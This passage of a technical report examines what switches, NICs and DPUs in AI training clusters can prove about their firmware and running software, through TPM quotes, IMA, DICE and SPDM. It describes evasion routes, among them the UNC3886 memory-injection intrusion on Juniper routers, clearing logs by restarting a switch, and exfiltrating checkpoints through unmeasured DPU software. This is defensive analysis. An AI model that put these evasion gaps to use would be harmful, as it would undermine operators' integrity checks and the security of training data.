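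### The NVLink 6 switch chip

For the next generation, NVIDIA documents measurements from the switch chip itself. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists 51 numbered measurements that the chip can return over SPDM. Of these, 32 are reserved and contain a fixed value. The other 19 fall into these groups:

| Subject | What the chip reports |
|---|---|
| Firmware | A hash of the security controller's firmware and a hash of the "NIC" firmware |
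| Settings | Four hashes, for the platform and "NIC" settings made by NVIDIA and by the equipment maker |
| Versions | Version numbers and security version numbers for both sets of firmware, and the version of the measurement format |
| Hardware | A hash of the hardware configuration and another for the individual chip's configuration |
| Debugging | Whether anyone has used a debug token, and the details of the token configuration |
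| Identity | Two firmware identifiers that should match the chip's certificates, and two sets of device identifiers |

"NIC" is an odd term for a switch chip, and NVIDIA doesn't explain it. The label may have carried over from NVIDIA's list for the ConnectX-8 network card, which has a very similar structure. In that case, "NIC firmware" means the switch chip's main firmware. A customer should ask NVIDIA to confirm this in writing, because this hash covers the code that handles traffic.

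A security version number is a counter that a manufacturer typically raises when it fixes a serious flaw. A verifier can use it to reject all releases below a certain number without keeping a list of their hashes.

Debug tokens grant special access for customer support or allow debug firmware. For each kind of token, the chip reports one bit that shows whether a token is in use now and another that shows whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. On a normal production chip, all the bits should be zero. If a technician applied a token and later removed it, the second bit would still show this, but only until the chip was reset. An inspector who visits once a month could therefore miss a token that was applied and removed between visits if the chip was then reset.

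On the GB200 tray, a separate chip measures the stored firmware image. The NVLink 6 chip measures and reports its own state, so it can include its settings and debug state, but the verifier has to trust the chip's internal root of trust. None of the 51 entries covers the chip's forwarding tables, so correct measurements wouldn't show where it is sending data. NVIDIA marks 17 of the 19 unreserved entries as having reference values, but its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* doesn't include the NVLink 6 chip among the devices whose reference files are available.

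### Why NVLink evidence doesn't carry over

Attestation support on NVLink trays doesn't show that InfiniBand or Ethernet switches have it too, because it depends on specific hardware. The GB200 tray relies on eRoTs fitted to its board, and NVLink 6 relies on a function of its chip. The two NVOS manuals show that sharing an operating system doesn't guarantee the same support.

In any GB200 cluster, gradients that leave the rack pass through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. An operator might be able to verify the firmware on the switch chips that carry traffic inside the rack but have no documented way to verify it on those that carry traffic between racks.

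### NVIDIA's Ethernet switches

Spectrum-X is NVIDIA's Ethernet platform for AI clusters. Its switches use Spectrum chips and run either Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's own operating system, or SONiC, an open-source one. Of the four newest models, the SN6600, SN6600-LD and SN6810-LD support both, while the SN6800-LD supports only Cumulus Linux, according to NVIDIA's *System Bring-Up* for the SN6000 series. For the SN5000 series, NVIDIA's *System Bring-Up* lists SONiC support only for the SN5600. Two switches with identical hardware can therefore run different operating systems and offer different evidence, so an operator can't tell from a purchase record what they will be able to check.

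NVIDIA's *Whats New* for Cumulus Linux 5.10 lists the SN3700C-S, SN5400 and SN5600 as secure boot switches, and the hardware manual for the SN6000 series (NVIDIA, 2026) includes "Secure-boot" in the product description of all four models.

The release notes for Cumulus Linux 5.10 also describe a case where secure boot blocked one of NVIDIA's own releases. Version 5.9.3 came with Shim 15.8 and set the switch to refuse Shim 15.7 and earlier, which were signed but had security holes. The next major release, 5.10, still used Shim 15.7, so customers moving from 5.9.3 to 5.10 had to follow a special upgrade procedure.

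Since release 5.17.0, Cumulus Linux has had a command that displays the switch's secure boot certificates and its list of revoked boot components. NVIDIA's *System Security* documents this command but no command for displaying TPM or SPDM evidence. The secure boot command's output can't substitute for a quote, because the operating system produces it and an altered operating system could falsify it.

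NVIDIA also appears to have left TPM attestation out of Cumulus Linux on purpose. In the NVOS manual, it describes the command for uploading TPM evidence as "pruned on CL", where "CL" apparently stands for Cumulus Linux. NVIDIA states explicitly that IMA isn't available on Cumulus Linux either.

The newest Spectrum switches have some of the necessary hardware. NVIDIA's *Cumulus Linux 5.18 Packages* lists software for a BMC on the Spectrum-6 switch and for an eRoT that protects it. An eRoT can produce signed measurements, as on the GB200 tray, but the package list doesn't show whether operators can request them on this switch. Even if operators can, the measurements would cover the BMC's software but not the Spectrum chip's firmware.

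A switch's firmware can change between minor releases of its operating system. NVIDIA's *What's New* for Cumulus Linux 5.18 requires owners of the SN6600-LD to move to release 5.18.2 or 5.18.3, which contain special firmware for new capabilities. Switches that skip this step can't install later releases. NVIDIA has tested both releases as part of its Spectrum-X reference architecture, so they are meant for AI clusters. No documented signed report lets an operator confirm that every switch received the new firmware.

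SONiC gives the owner more control over secure boot. According to NVIDIA's *Protect Your Network with Secure Boot in SONiC*, owners can sign the operating system with their own private keys, so that a switch runs only images they have approved. The article confirms that Spectrum-4 switches support secure boot, but it doesn't discuss measured boot or quotes. An owner who added measured boot to a custom SONiC image would also have to supply the expected hashes.

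### Ethernet switches from other companies

Broadcom sells switch chips to companies that build switches around them and decide whether to include a TPM and how the processor boots. What these switches measure and report therefore varies by builder. A TPM that measures the processor doesn't necessarily measure the Broadcom chip.

Dell says four of its switches have TPMs: the Z9864F-ON, Z9664F-ON, Z9432F-ON and S5448F-ON. All four can run Dell's version of SONiC, but releases 4.1.x and earlier can be installed and started only with secure boot off. Anyone with console access can change that setting in a firmware menu, which may require a password based on the switch's service tag. A remote verifier would therefore need proof that secure boot is on. PCR 7 could provide it if the switch records its secure boot policy there, but a switch can have a TPM without doing so.

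Vendors can add these features to switches separately. Nokia's *What's new* for release 25.7 of SR Linux, its network operating system, lists secure boot and TPM keys for both the 7250 IXR-18e and the 7220 IXR-H5, but measured boot only for the 7250 IXR-18e. An H5 switch with a genuine attestation key could prove which TPM signed a quote, but the quote would be of little use if the boot process hadn't recorded anything in the TPM's registers.

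Of these companies, Arista has the most complete documentation because it covers both signature checks at boot and remote checks of PCRs through attestz. It is still unclear whether any of those PCRs covers the switch chip's firmware.

Cisco's documented attestation interface is for IOS XR, but its data-centre switches for AI networks run NX-OS. Operators shouldn't assume that NX-OS has the same interface, or that Cumulus Linux has the TPM commands found in NVOS.

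### Comparison at boot

In this table, "documented" means that the vendor describes the feature for that product. "Not found" means that the relevant manual pages or release notes describe related features but not this one. "Open" means that the documents discussed here don't settle the matter. The last column covers only signed evidence, because a chip may check its own firmware without reporting anything.

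| Product, software and date | TPM | Secure boot | Measured boot | Remote quote | Switch-chip firmware in signed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA InfiniBand switches, NVOS 25.02 (June 2026) | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Not found |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVLink tray, NVOS 25.02.4282 (March 2026) | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented, through eRoTs |
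| NVIDIA NVLink 6 switch chip, attestation document 5.0 (2026) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Documented, from the chip itself |
| NVIDIA Spectrum switches, Cumulus Linux 5.17 and 5.18 (hardware manual of July 2026) | Not found | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-4 switches, SONiC (version and date not given) | Open | Documented | Open | Open | Not found |
| Dell switches, Enterprise SONiC after 4.1.x (undated) | Documented | Documented | Open | Open | Open |
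| Nokia 7250 IXR-18e, SR Linux 25.7 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Open | Open |
| Nokia 7220 IXR-H5, SR Linux 25.7 | Documented | Documented | Not found | Open | Open |
| Arista switches with attestz (2026) | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Open |
| Cisco routers, IOS XR (2020) | Documented | Open | Documented | Documented | Open |
| Cisco data-centre switches, NX-OS | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

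## What can change after a switch has booted?

A switch may run for months between restarts, and its boot quote remains an accurate record of what it loaded at startup. If an intruder alters a running program, nothing extends the boot registers, so the TPM signs the same values as before, even if the verifier sends a fresh nonce.

Kandula (2023), in *Building Trustworthy Network*, therefore treats the integrity of the running network operating system as a separate matter from boot integrity. Four kinds of change can follow a clean boot:

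- **New executables.** An intruder copies a program onto the switch and runs it, or replaces one that the switch starts after its kernel.
- **Injected code.** An intruder writes instructions into the memory of a running program. The program's file on disk stays the same.
- **Changed configuration.** Someone with an administrator's account instructs the approved software to do something new, such as copying one port's traffic to another.
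- **Changed forwarding tables.** An intruder who controls the operating system writes false entries, so the switch chip sends packets somewhere else.

### How IMA records files

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues measured boot past the kernel. It works as follows, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*:

1. The kernel hashes PCRs 0 to 9 together and makes the result the first entry in a log, which ties the log to that boot.
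2. When a program opens or runs a file, the kernel looks for a rule in the owner's policy that covers it.
3. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents.
4. If the hash is new since boot, the kernel adds an entry to the log and extends a PCR, usually PCR 10.
5. A verifier requests a quote and the log, then replays and checks the log as it does for the boot stages.

Intel explains that step 4 happens before the kernel allows access to the file, so a malicious program can't remove its own measurement once it is running.

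The toy hash from the kernel example, the last three digits of 31a + 17b + 7, shows both the strength and the limit of this. If the first log entry is 120 and the switch's routing program has the hash 305, the register goes from 000 to 047 and then to 649. If an intruder then runs a tool with the hash 771, the register becomes 233. The intruder can delete the tool and its log entry, but the remaining log replays to 649 while the TPM signs 233.

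If the intruder instead injects code into the running routing program, the kernel opens no new file, so the register stays at 649, the log replays correctly and every entry matches its reference value.

The policy determines how much IMA records. Its rules, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* (2008), can either measure files or exclude them, so a verifier needs to know which policy is in force. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested IMA on servers, with a broad policy that measured every executed file and every file that the root user read. Compiling a Linux kernel as root opens a great many files, but IMA caused no noticeable slowdown. The paper didn't test switches, whose management processors may be slower, but a switch also opens far fewer new files than a compiler does.

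If one program has a file open for writing while another reads it, the contents may change after the kernel has hashed them. IMA records this in its log as a violation instead of the usual hash, and a verifier that skips such entries could miss a modified file.

Restarting into a new kernel without resetting the hardware (Linux calls this kexec) leaves PCR 10 unchanged, so the verifier needs the logs from both before and after the restart. Linux can carry the old log across, but it loses any measurements made between loading the new kernel and starting it. The log then no longer matches the register, so operators who use kexec to shorten outages should expect some false alarms.

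### What IMA misses

The IMA documentation puts changes to memory after a file is first accessed out of scope. IMA also relies on the kernel to take the measurements, and *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on measuring software at run time, points out that even the improved versions of IMA depend on a correct kernel. An intruder who takes over the kernel can't undo measurements already recorded, but can stop new ones.

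Data can also change what an approved program does. If the policy covers only executables, running a malicious Python script adds only the ordinary Python interpreter to the log. A policy that covers files read by root could catch the script, but commands typed into a shell or sent through a management interface may never exist as a file.

Keylime is an open-source system that collects and appraises IMA logs and TPM quotes from many machines. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises an experimental study of Keylime with IMA that found five vulnerabilities that attackers could use to evade detection. The study also found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. A correct IMA report is therefore good evidence about the files that the policy covers but weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

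### Blocking unapproved files

Junos OS, the FreeBSD-based operating system on many Juniper routers, uses a mechanism called veriexec. Juniper Networks' *Verified Exec (Veriexec) File Signing and Verification for Junos OS* describes a signed manifest that lists the hash, path and permissions of each protected file. A loader checks the manifest's signature and passes the contents to the kernel. The kernel then runs only executables with a matching entry and blocks changes to protected files.

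IMA has a similar feature, appraisal, which checks a file's signature or hash and denies access if the check fails. Veriexec won't run an exact copy of an approved program from another directory, because the path doesn't match the manifest. IMA appraisal doesn't check the file's name, so a renamed program still passes, although the measurement log records the new name.

Enforcement of this kind stops a malicious file from running, which measurement alone can't do, but it doesn't give a remote party any evidence. An operator can run a command on a Juniper router to check whether veriexec is enforcing its rules, but the router's own operating system produces the answer. On some platforms, Juniper also offers a version of Junos OS with enforcement turned off, so a verifier would want a boot measurement that shows which version started.

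Veriexec also makes an exception for scripts, allowing the standard shell to run arbitrary ones. Juniper treats these scripts much like commands from a logged-in user and relies on passwords and permissions to control them.

### UNC3886 on Juniper routers

In July 2024, Juniper received a report of possible malware on a set of its MX Series routers. Its engineers found six malicious programs designed to take over Junos OS devices remotely, according to Juniper Networks' *The RedPenguin Malware Incident* (2025). Mandiant, a security company within Google Cloud, attributes the campaign to UNC3886, an espionage group that it links to China.

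The routers ran versions of Junos OS that Juniper no longer supported, but they had veriexec. The intruders got in with legitimate credentials and reached the system's shell, according to SecurityWeek's account of Mandiant's analysis. Juniper concludes that the intruders had root privileges, which suggests someone had already stolen a root credential.

Veriexec would have blocked the intruders' own programs, and turning it off could have triggered alerts. The intruders instead injected malicious code into the memory of a legitimate process, as Mandiant explains in Security Affairs' *China linked APT UNC3886 targets EOL Juniper routers*. Veriexec had approved that process when it started and didn't check it again. Juniper has since fixed CVE-2025-21590, the flaw that made this possible. Its engineers couldn't establish whether the intruders had used other flaws, because the software was old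 and there was little forensic evidence.

The reported technique changed a running process, so a boot quote would probably have shown nothing wrong. A file-based log would have listed the program with its correct hash, because the program's file was genuine.

Such a log might still have recorded the malicious programs, which Juniper found as files on the routers. Juniper has published the files' hashes. If the intruders loaded any of these files in a way that the measurement policy covered, the log would have contained an unknown hash. Their malware disabled ordinary logging, but that wouldn't have erased the hash. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether this would have happened.

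Juniper advises customers to upgrade and offers a tool that runs on the router and scans it for malware Juniper has already identified. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the router is free of new malware.

Some vendors check memory directly. A Cisco guide to software integrity on IOS XE, one of its router operating systems, includes a procedure for exporting the code section of the main process's memory and comparing its hash with that of a known-good copy. The comparison works because a program's code should stay the same while its data changes, and it can catch changes that IMA misses. The procedure is manual, though, and a compromised operating system could presumably export a clean copy.

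### What network operating systems offer at run time

Cisco's IOS XR has the most complete documented design. *Trust in IOS XR* describes how Cisco signs every program and the kernel checks the signature against a certificate held in a hardware security module. IMA can log each program that starts, block those with bad signatures, or both. The router extends the run-time measurements into PCRs, and the operator can compare a signed quote and log with hashes that Cisco supplies for each release.

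The article is undated and describes part of this as future work. The IOS XR data model that YumaWorks catalogued in 2020 already had fields for an IMA entry's file name, hash, register and signature, so Cisco had at least defined the interface by then. Cisco also describes protections that make code injection harder, such as memory that a program can write to or execute from but not both, but these produce no evidence for a verifier. IMA therefore doesn't fully support Cisco's conclusion that an operator can trust the running software to be untampered.

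Juniper uses IMA in Junos OS Evolved, its Linux-based operating system. According to Juniper Networks' *Running Third-Party Applications Natively With Signing Keys*, the system requires signatures on executables and shared libraries, but not on scripts, Docker containers or the applications inside containers. Since release 22.4R1, owners have been able to add their own signing keys. An intruder with enough administrative access could perhaps also add a key and use it to sign a malicious program. IMA can measure the addition of keys if its policy includes them, and a verifier should then look for those entries in the measurement log.

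| Operating system | Run-time measurements for a remote verifier | Blocks unapproved executables at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco IOS XR | Documented, partly as future work | Documented |
| Juniper Junos OS | Not found | Documented (veriexec) |
| Juniper Junos OS Evolved | IMA documented, remote quote open | Documented, except in containers |
| NVIDIA NVOS for InfiniBand | Documented, but off by default | Not found |
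| NVIDIA Cumulus Linux | Unavailable | Not found |
| SONiC | Not found | Not found |
| Extreme SLX-OS | Not found | Open |

"Not found" and "open" mean the same as in the earlier comparison. Dell's SONiC instructions cover only secure boot. Extreme Networks' *Verifying Measured Boot* describes comparing boot hashes with values on a remote server, and it also covers only the boot process.

SONiC runs on Linux, so an owner who builds a custom image could turn on IMA and collect the results with Keylime. But SONiC runs most of its services in containers, which complicate the measurements. Ordinary IMA keeps one log for the whole machine, and two containers can hold different files under the same name. *PDRIMA* cites two designs that adapt IMA to containers by splitting the log and the PCRs.

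### Legitimate updates

A software update changes hashes just as an attack does. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes how a verifier with only a list of approved hashes can't distinguish a new release from tampering. The owner can add the new hashes before each update, but if they miss one file, a healthy switch will fail attestation.

Logging file signatures reduces this work. *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI* describes how Fedora, a general-purpose Linux distribution, can attach a signature to every packaged file. IMA then logs each file's hash with its signature, and a verifier can accept an updated file by checking the signature against Fedora's public certificate. A network operating system's supplier could sign its files in the same way.

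A verifier that accepts any valid signature has the same drawback as secure boot. Old releases have valid signatures too, so an intruder could reinstall a program with a known flaw. Operators could accept signatures during an update and return to exact hashes once every switch has the new release.

### Configuration and forwarding tables

The manufacturer can publish the hash of a switch's kernel, but not of its configuration file, because only the owner knows which addresses, accounts and copying rules each switch should have. The owner therefore has to keep an approved configuration for each switch and compute the reference value from it.

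IMA can hash a configuration file when the switch reads it, if the policy includes that file. *PDRIMA* mentions USIM, a research system that measures text files IMA doesn't cover. Both methods measure only files, but a switch may be running settings that nobody has saved. An administrator could add a rule that copies a port's traffic, then remove the rule an hour later, without changing the saved file. To detect this, the owner would need signed evidence of the settings in use.

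Forwarding tables are even harder to check, because they change whenever a link fails or a route moves. A check would need a hash of the tables that the switch chip actually uses, a signature from hardware that the operating system can't control, and an expected value calculated from the state of the network at that moment. If the operating system reports the tables itself, a compromised one can report the entries it should have installed. A healthy switch can also fail the check if the verifier calculates the expected value a second too early or too late.

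*Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025) reviews research on networks in which central software controls the switches. It lists integrity checks on table entries, and on the programs loaded into switch chips, as open research directions. It also lists as an open question whether a hardware root of trust could verify forwarding programs written in P4, a language used for some chips. Overhead and detection results from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find for a working system that attests forwarding tables, so an operator shouldn't plan on having such a system.

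The review also covers indirect methods. A controller can send probe packets and check whether they arrive where they should, but testing everything a programmable switch stores this way requires too many test cases. Probes would also miss a switch that forwards every packet correctly but sends a second copy elsewhere. Keeping the same state on several switches makes it possible to compare the copies, but may add processing time to every packet.

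### How often to ask for a new quote

Suppose a verifier attests a switch every T minutes, and an intruder starts a new program on it at a random moment. If IMA measures the program, the next check will reveal it after T/2 minutes on average and T minutes at most. The operator then needs some further time, d, to appraise the evidence and take the switch out of service:

`average exposure = T/2 + d`

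`longest exposure = T + d`

The table applies this to one port that carries 400 gigabits per second, or 3 terabytes per minute, with d set to one minute.

| T | Average exposure | Data through the port | Longest exposure | Data through the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 31 minutes | 93 TB | 61 minutes | 183 TB |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 TB | 11 minutes | 33 TB |
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 TB | 2 minutes | 6 TB |

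Frequent checks limit how long an intruder can tamper with gradients. They do much less to prevent theft, since a 200-gigabyte model could pass through this port in four seconds. Appraisal can be quick. In the 2019 bare-metal cloud experiments, Keylime detected policy violations in under a second and could then automatically revoke a server's network encryption keys. A switch that forwards unencrypted traffic has no such keys, so the operator has to route around it.

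A program that starts and stops between two checks still appears in the next report, because its log entry remains until the switch restarts. An intruder could restart the switch to clear the record, so the verifier should treat an unexplained restart as suspicious. TPM 2.0 quotes help the verifier detect restarts because they include a signed count of resets.

Changing T makes no difference for code that IMA never measures, because every check examines the same registers and log, and neither records that code. The code remains until someone notices the intrusion by other means or a restart clears the switch's memory. If the operator restarts a switch every 90 days, undetected code injected at a random moment survives for 45 days on average.

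More frequent restarts would shorten that period and force the intruder to break in again or leave something on the switch that survives a restart, such as a file that IMA could measure. But each restart takes the switch out of service while the training run continues, and an intruder with stolen credentials can log in again afterwards.

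## How do NICs and DPUs prove their identity and firmware?

NVIDIA's NICs and DPUs use DICE to create their signing keys each time they start, so changed firmware gets different keys. A switch's TPM, by contrast, signs with the same attestation key whatever software the switch runs. The NICs and DPUs send their certificates and signed measurements over SPDM.

### One key for each layer of firmware

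DICE starts from the unique device secret, a random number that differs from chip to chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre equipment, sets requirements for this secret in *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023). Only the chip's key generator may read the secret, and nobody may overwrite it after the factory has set up the chip.

The chip can generate the secret itself, or factory equipment can generate it and write it into the chip. The second method is riskier because the secret exists outside the chip for a time, and anyone who copied it could build a clone with the same keys. Palmer advises protecting keys as if an attacker already controlled the factory's network.

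Chips divide the work differently, but the startup sequence is roughly this:

1. Code in read-only memory hashes the first replaceable firmware.
2. It feeds the device secret and that hash into a one-way function, which produces a new secret for that firmware.
3. It derives a key pair from the new secret and issues a certificate containing the public key and the firmware's hash.
4. It blocks access to the device secret until the next restart, then runs the firmware.
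5. That firmware does the same for the next layer, using its own secret in place of the device secret. It erases its secret and private key before handing over control.

With two layers of firmware, the secrets are:

`s1 = F(s0 || h1)`

`s2 = F(s1 || h2)`

Here s0 is the device secret, h1 is the hash of the first firmware, h2 is the hash of the runtime firmware that follows, and F is the one-way function. We can use the toy hash from the kernel example as F. If s0 is 268 and h1 is 540, then 31 × 268 + 17 × 540 + 7 = 17,495, so s1 is 495. If h2 is 719, then 31 × 495 + 17 × 719 + 7 = 27,575, so s2 is 575.

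| Card | s0 | h1 | s1 | h2 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | 268 | 540 | 495 | 719 | 575 |
| Altered runtime firmware | 268 | 540 | 495 | 356 | 404 |
| Altered first firmware | 268 | 173 | 256 | 719 | 166 |
| Another card with approved firmware | 731 | 540 | 848 | 719 | 518 |

The altered runtime firmware receives 404 instead of 575, so it gets a different key pair. To calculate 575, it would need s1, which the previous layer has erased. Altering the first firmware changes both keys, even if the runtime firmware is unchanged.

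These secrets never leave the chip, so a verifier can't repeat the calculation as it can with a TPM's registers, and relies on the certificates instead. The previous layer issued the altered runtime firmware a genuine certificate containing the hash 356. The altered firmware can't replace it with one containing 719, because it lacks the previous layer's private key.

Altered first firmware is more dangerous, just as an altered boot loader is on a switch. The firmware's own certificate contains the wrong hash, 173, but the firmware holds the key that signs the next certificate, so it can put any hash in that one.

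A legitimate firmware update also changes the keys, so the old certificate refers to a key that the device no longer produces. The Open Compute Project calls this certificate deactivation. A manufacturer can't visit every card after every update to issue a new certificate, but it can certify a key that updates don't change, and the card can then issue later certificates itself.

### The BlueField-3 certificate chain

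NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain with six levels, L1 to L6.

| Certificate | Origin | Role or contents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Included in the BlueField-3 image | Presumably NVIDIA's root and intermediate authorities |
| L4 | Installed during production, in write-protected memory | Presumably the identity of the individual card |
| L5 | Generated at boot, in volatile memory | FWID-0, a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware |
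| L6 | Generated at boot, in volatile memory | FWID-1, a hash of the runtime firmware |

The card signs its measurements with L6's private key. To check a signature, the verifier works back through the certificate chain from L6 to the root, L1, and compares L1 with a copy it obtained separately from NVIDIA. It can't rely on the L1 the card sends, since an attacker could send a complete chain with their own root.

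The verifier should also record each card's L4 certificate at installation. Otherwise a compromised card could forward the request to a healthy card and return that card's answer, as in the relay attack on switches.

NVIDIA doesn't specify which of the card's processors runs the "runtime firmware" in FWID-1. Its list of BlueField-3 measurements uses the terms "first mutable code" and "runtime firmware" only for the platform security controller (PSC), a small processor that acts as the card's root of trust. If the certificates use the terms the same way, someone could replace the NIC firmware without changing L5, L6 or the signing key. A valid certificate chain would then show that the PSC started approved code, but the verifier would need the measurements to learn anything about the NIC firmware.

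NVIDIA followed a draft from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind TPMs and DICE, and put the firmware hashes in a certificate field that the group's registry reserves for a different structure. A general-purpose verifier that follows the registry strictly could also misread the field or reject the certificate.

SPDM lets a device keep several certificate chains in numbered slots. NVIDIA's chain is in slot 0, and owners can install their own chains in other slots. Palmer describes a similar option, in which the owner's certificate authority signs another certificate for the device's identity key. An owner who replaces the manufacturer's chain instead of adding to it loses a secure way to reset the device. But the BlueField BMC's interface for requesting measurements supports only slot 0, according to NVIDIA, so owners who use it still depend on NVIDIA's chain.

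The chain in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* has the same basic structure, with L1 to L3 in the device image and L4 from the factory. The older ConnectX-7 has a longer chain, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates*, and signs with the key for L7. Verifier software written for exactly six certificates would therefore fail on a ConnectX-7.

### The SPDM exchange

SPDM comes from DMTF, an industry body that develops standards for managing computers. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* lists the commands that its devices support under version 1.1 of the protocol. A full exchange has six steps:

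1. **Version.** The requester, often the server's BMC, asks which versions of SPDM the card supports (GET_VERSION).
2. **Capabilities.** It asks what the card can do (GET_CAPABILITIES). NVIDIA's devices can provide certificates, answer challenges and sign measurements.
3. **Algorithms.** The two sides agree on algorithms (NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS). NVIDIA lists SHA-384 for hashing and signatures on the P-384 elliptic curve.
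4. **Certificates.** The requester asks for a hash of each certificate chain (GET_DIGESTS). If it doesn't already have a chain with that hash, it downloads the chain (GET_CERTIFICATE).
5. **Challenge.** It sends a nonce, and the card signs the nonce together with a record of the earlier messages (CHALLENGE).
6. **Measurements.** It sends another nonce and asks for one measurement or all of them (GET_MEASUREMENTS). The card returns the values with a signature.

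The challenge proves that the card holds the private key for its certificate. Someone who has only copied the certificate can't sign the new nonce. Signing the earlier messages also reveals whether anyone on the path altered them, for instance to try to make the two sides use a weaker algorithm.

An eighth command, RESPOND_IF_READY, lets the requester collect an answer later if the card needs more time.

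A requester that needs only measurements can skip the challenge if it requests a signature with them, since a signature over a fresh nonce also proves that the card holds the key. SPDM also allows unsigned measurements. These may be useful to a BMC that receives them directly from a card, but a remote party can't tell whether the BMC made them up.

The exchange provides evidence about a card, and Palmer's procedure requires the server, or a service acting for it, to decide whether the card is acceptable. The server or service must first establish which devices are present, because a card that never replies produces no bad measurements. It then collects and checks each device's evidence and decides whether to admit the device, admit it with reduced functions, exclude it or disable it. Each device's evidence covers only that device. A NIC may pass messages to a device attached behind it, but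 it isn't responsible for verifying that device.

### Reading a ConnectX-8 report

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* defines 51 numbered entries, 31 of them reserved in the current format. Suppose an operator requests all the entries from a ConnectX-8 and compares them with the reference values for the approved release. The values in this example are invented, and each hash is shortened to its first four digits.

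| Entry | Subject | Card's value | Expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format of the report | 1.3.0 | 1.3.0 | Match |
| 2 | Hash of PSC firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| 3 and 4 | Hashes of the equipment maker's platform and NIC settings | 90ab, 13f2 | 90ab, 13f2 | Match |
| 5 and 6 | Hashes of NVIDIA's platform and NIC settings | c47d, 5e08 | c47d, 5e08 | Match |
| 8 | Version of NIC firmware | Previous release | Approved release | Mismatch |
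| 9 | Security version of platform firmware | 3 | 3 | Match |
| 10 | Security version of NIC firmware | 4 | 5 | Too low |
| 11 | Hash of NIC firmware | e805 | 2b6d | Mismatch |
| 14 | Debug-token status | 4 | 0 | Mismatch |
| 18 | Minimum security version for NIC firmware | 4 | None from NVIDIA | Operator's decision |

Entry 11 shows that the card isn't running the approved NIC firmware, but not why. The operator looks up e805 and finds it among the reference values for the previous release, which agrees with entry 8. The firmware is therefore genuine but old. Entry 10 makes the problem more serious, because a card at security version 4 probably still has a flaw that version 5 fixed.

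The minimum in entry 18 is presumably the oldest security version that the card will accept. In this example it is 4, so even after an update, someone with permission to change the firmware could reinstall the old release. To prevent this, the operator would want to raise the minimum to 5 once the new release is working. NVIDIA supplies no reference value for this entry, so a verifier that only compares reports with NVIDIA's files would not check it.

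As on the NVLink 6 chip, each kind of debug token has two status bits. Bits 0 and 1 are for a customer-support token, bits 2 and 3 for a debug-firmware token, and bits 4 and 5 for an "FRC token", which NVIDIA doesn't explain. A value of 4 means only bit 2 is set: someone has applied a debug-firmware token since the last reset, but it is no longer in use. If the token were still active, bit 3 would also be set and the value would be 12.

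An old release might be the result of a missed update, but one that appears with a recent debug token deserves an investigation, even though all the settings match. Entry 50 describes the token configuration, including the chip's unique identifier and a firmware version.

Entries 15 and 16 tie the report to the certificates. They repeat FWID-0 and FWID-1 and should equal the values in L5 and L6. Entry 17 identifies the model, so the verifier can select the right reference record.

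The verifier has to read entry 1 first, because NVIDIA has changed what some entry numbers mean between format versions. In format 1.1.0, entry 14 was reserved, and a healthy card reported it with every bit set. In format 1.3.0, the same value would mean every debug token was in use. Entry 18 held device identifiers in 1.1.0, was unused in 1.2.0 and holds the minimum security versions in 1.3.0.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* gives almost the same list for the newer card, but supplies no reference value for the hash of the hardware configuration. The card's owner can still save that hash at installation and watch for changes.

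Both lists cover firmware and settings from NVIDIA and the equipment maker. Neither includes the rules an operator loads to direct packets through the card, or the memory a server has opened to RDMA connections. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the card hashes its firmware again for each request or repeats a hash from startup. If it repeats the startup hash, code that an intruder injects later wouldn't change the report.

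### What BlueField-3 adds and omits

A BlueField-3 has more software than a ConnectX-8 but a much shorter report. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 entries, and only five have reference values.

| Subject | ConnectX-8 | BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|
| PSC firmware | Hash with a reference value | Hash with a reference value |
| NIC firmware | Hash with a reference value | Hash with a reference value |
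| Arm firmware | No entry | Hash with a reference value |
| Settings | Four hashes with reference values | Four hashes of "security configuration" without reference values |
| Firmware versions | Readable numbers | No entry |
| Protection against old firmware | Readable security versions | Two hashes of rollback counters without reference values |
| Debug tokens | Readable status bits | No separate entry |
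| Linux kernel, system files and services | No entry | No entry |

Rollback counters normally stop a device from accepting firmware older than a certain version. The BlueField-3 reports only card-specific hashes of its counters. Operators can save these hashes when a card enters service and investigate any change, but a changed hash doesn't show the counter's value, so they can't set a minimum security version as they can for a ConnectX-8. They need a list of approved firmware hashes instead.

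Debug status may be part of the "security configuration" hashes, but NVIDIA doesn't define what those contain, so a customer who cares about debug access would need to ask.

The table's entry for "ARM Firmware" also lacks a definition. Arm processors in servers commonly run Arm Trusted Firmware (ATF), then UEFI, then the operating system. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Firmware Release Notes* group ATF and UEFI together in a feature for querying their version, so "ARM Firmware" probably means those two. No entry names the Linux kernel, the system's files, containers or the services that run on the DPU.

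On this evidence, the BlueField-3's SPDM report doesn't cover its Linux system, so an intruder could install a program there without changing any of the report's 11 entries.

This gap matters for a DPU on a training cluster's front-end network. A BlueField-3 can appear to a server as a disk through the standard virtio-blk interface. If the operator uses this to reach network storage, a service on the DPU may handle every checkpoint the server saves. Someone who modified that service could send a copy of each one elsewhere, and the PSC, NIC and Arm firmware hashes would still match their expected values.

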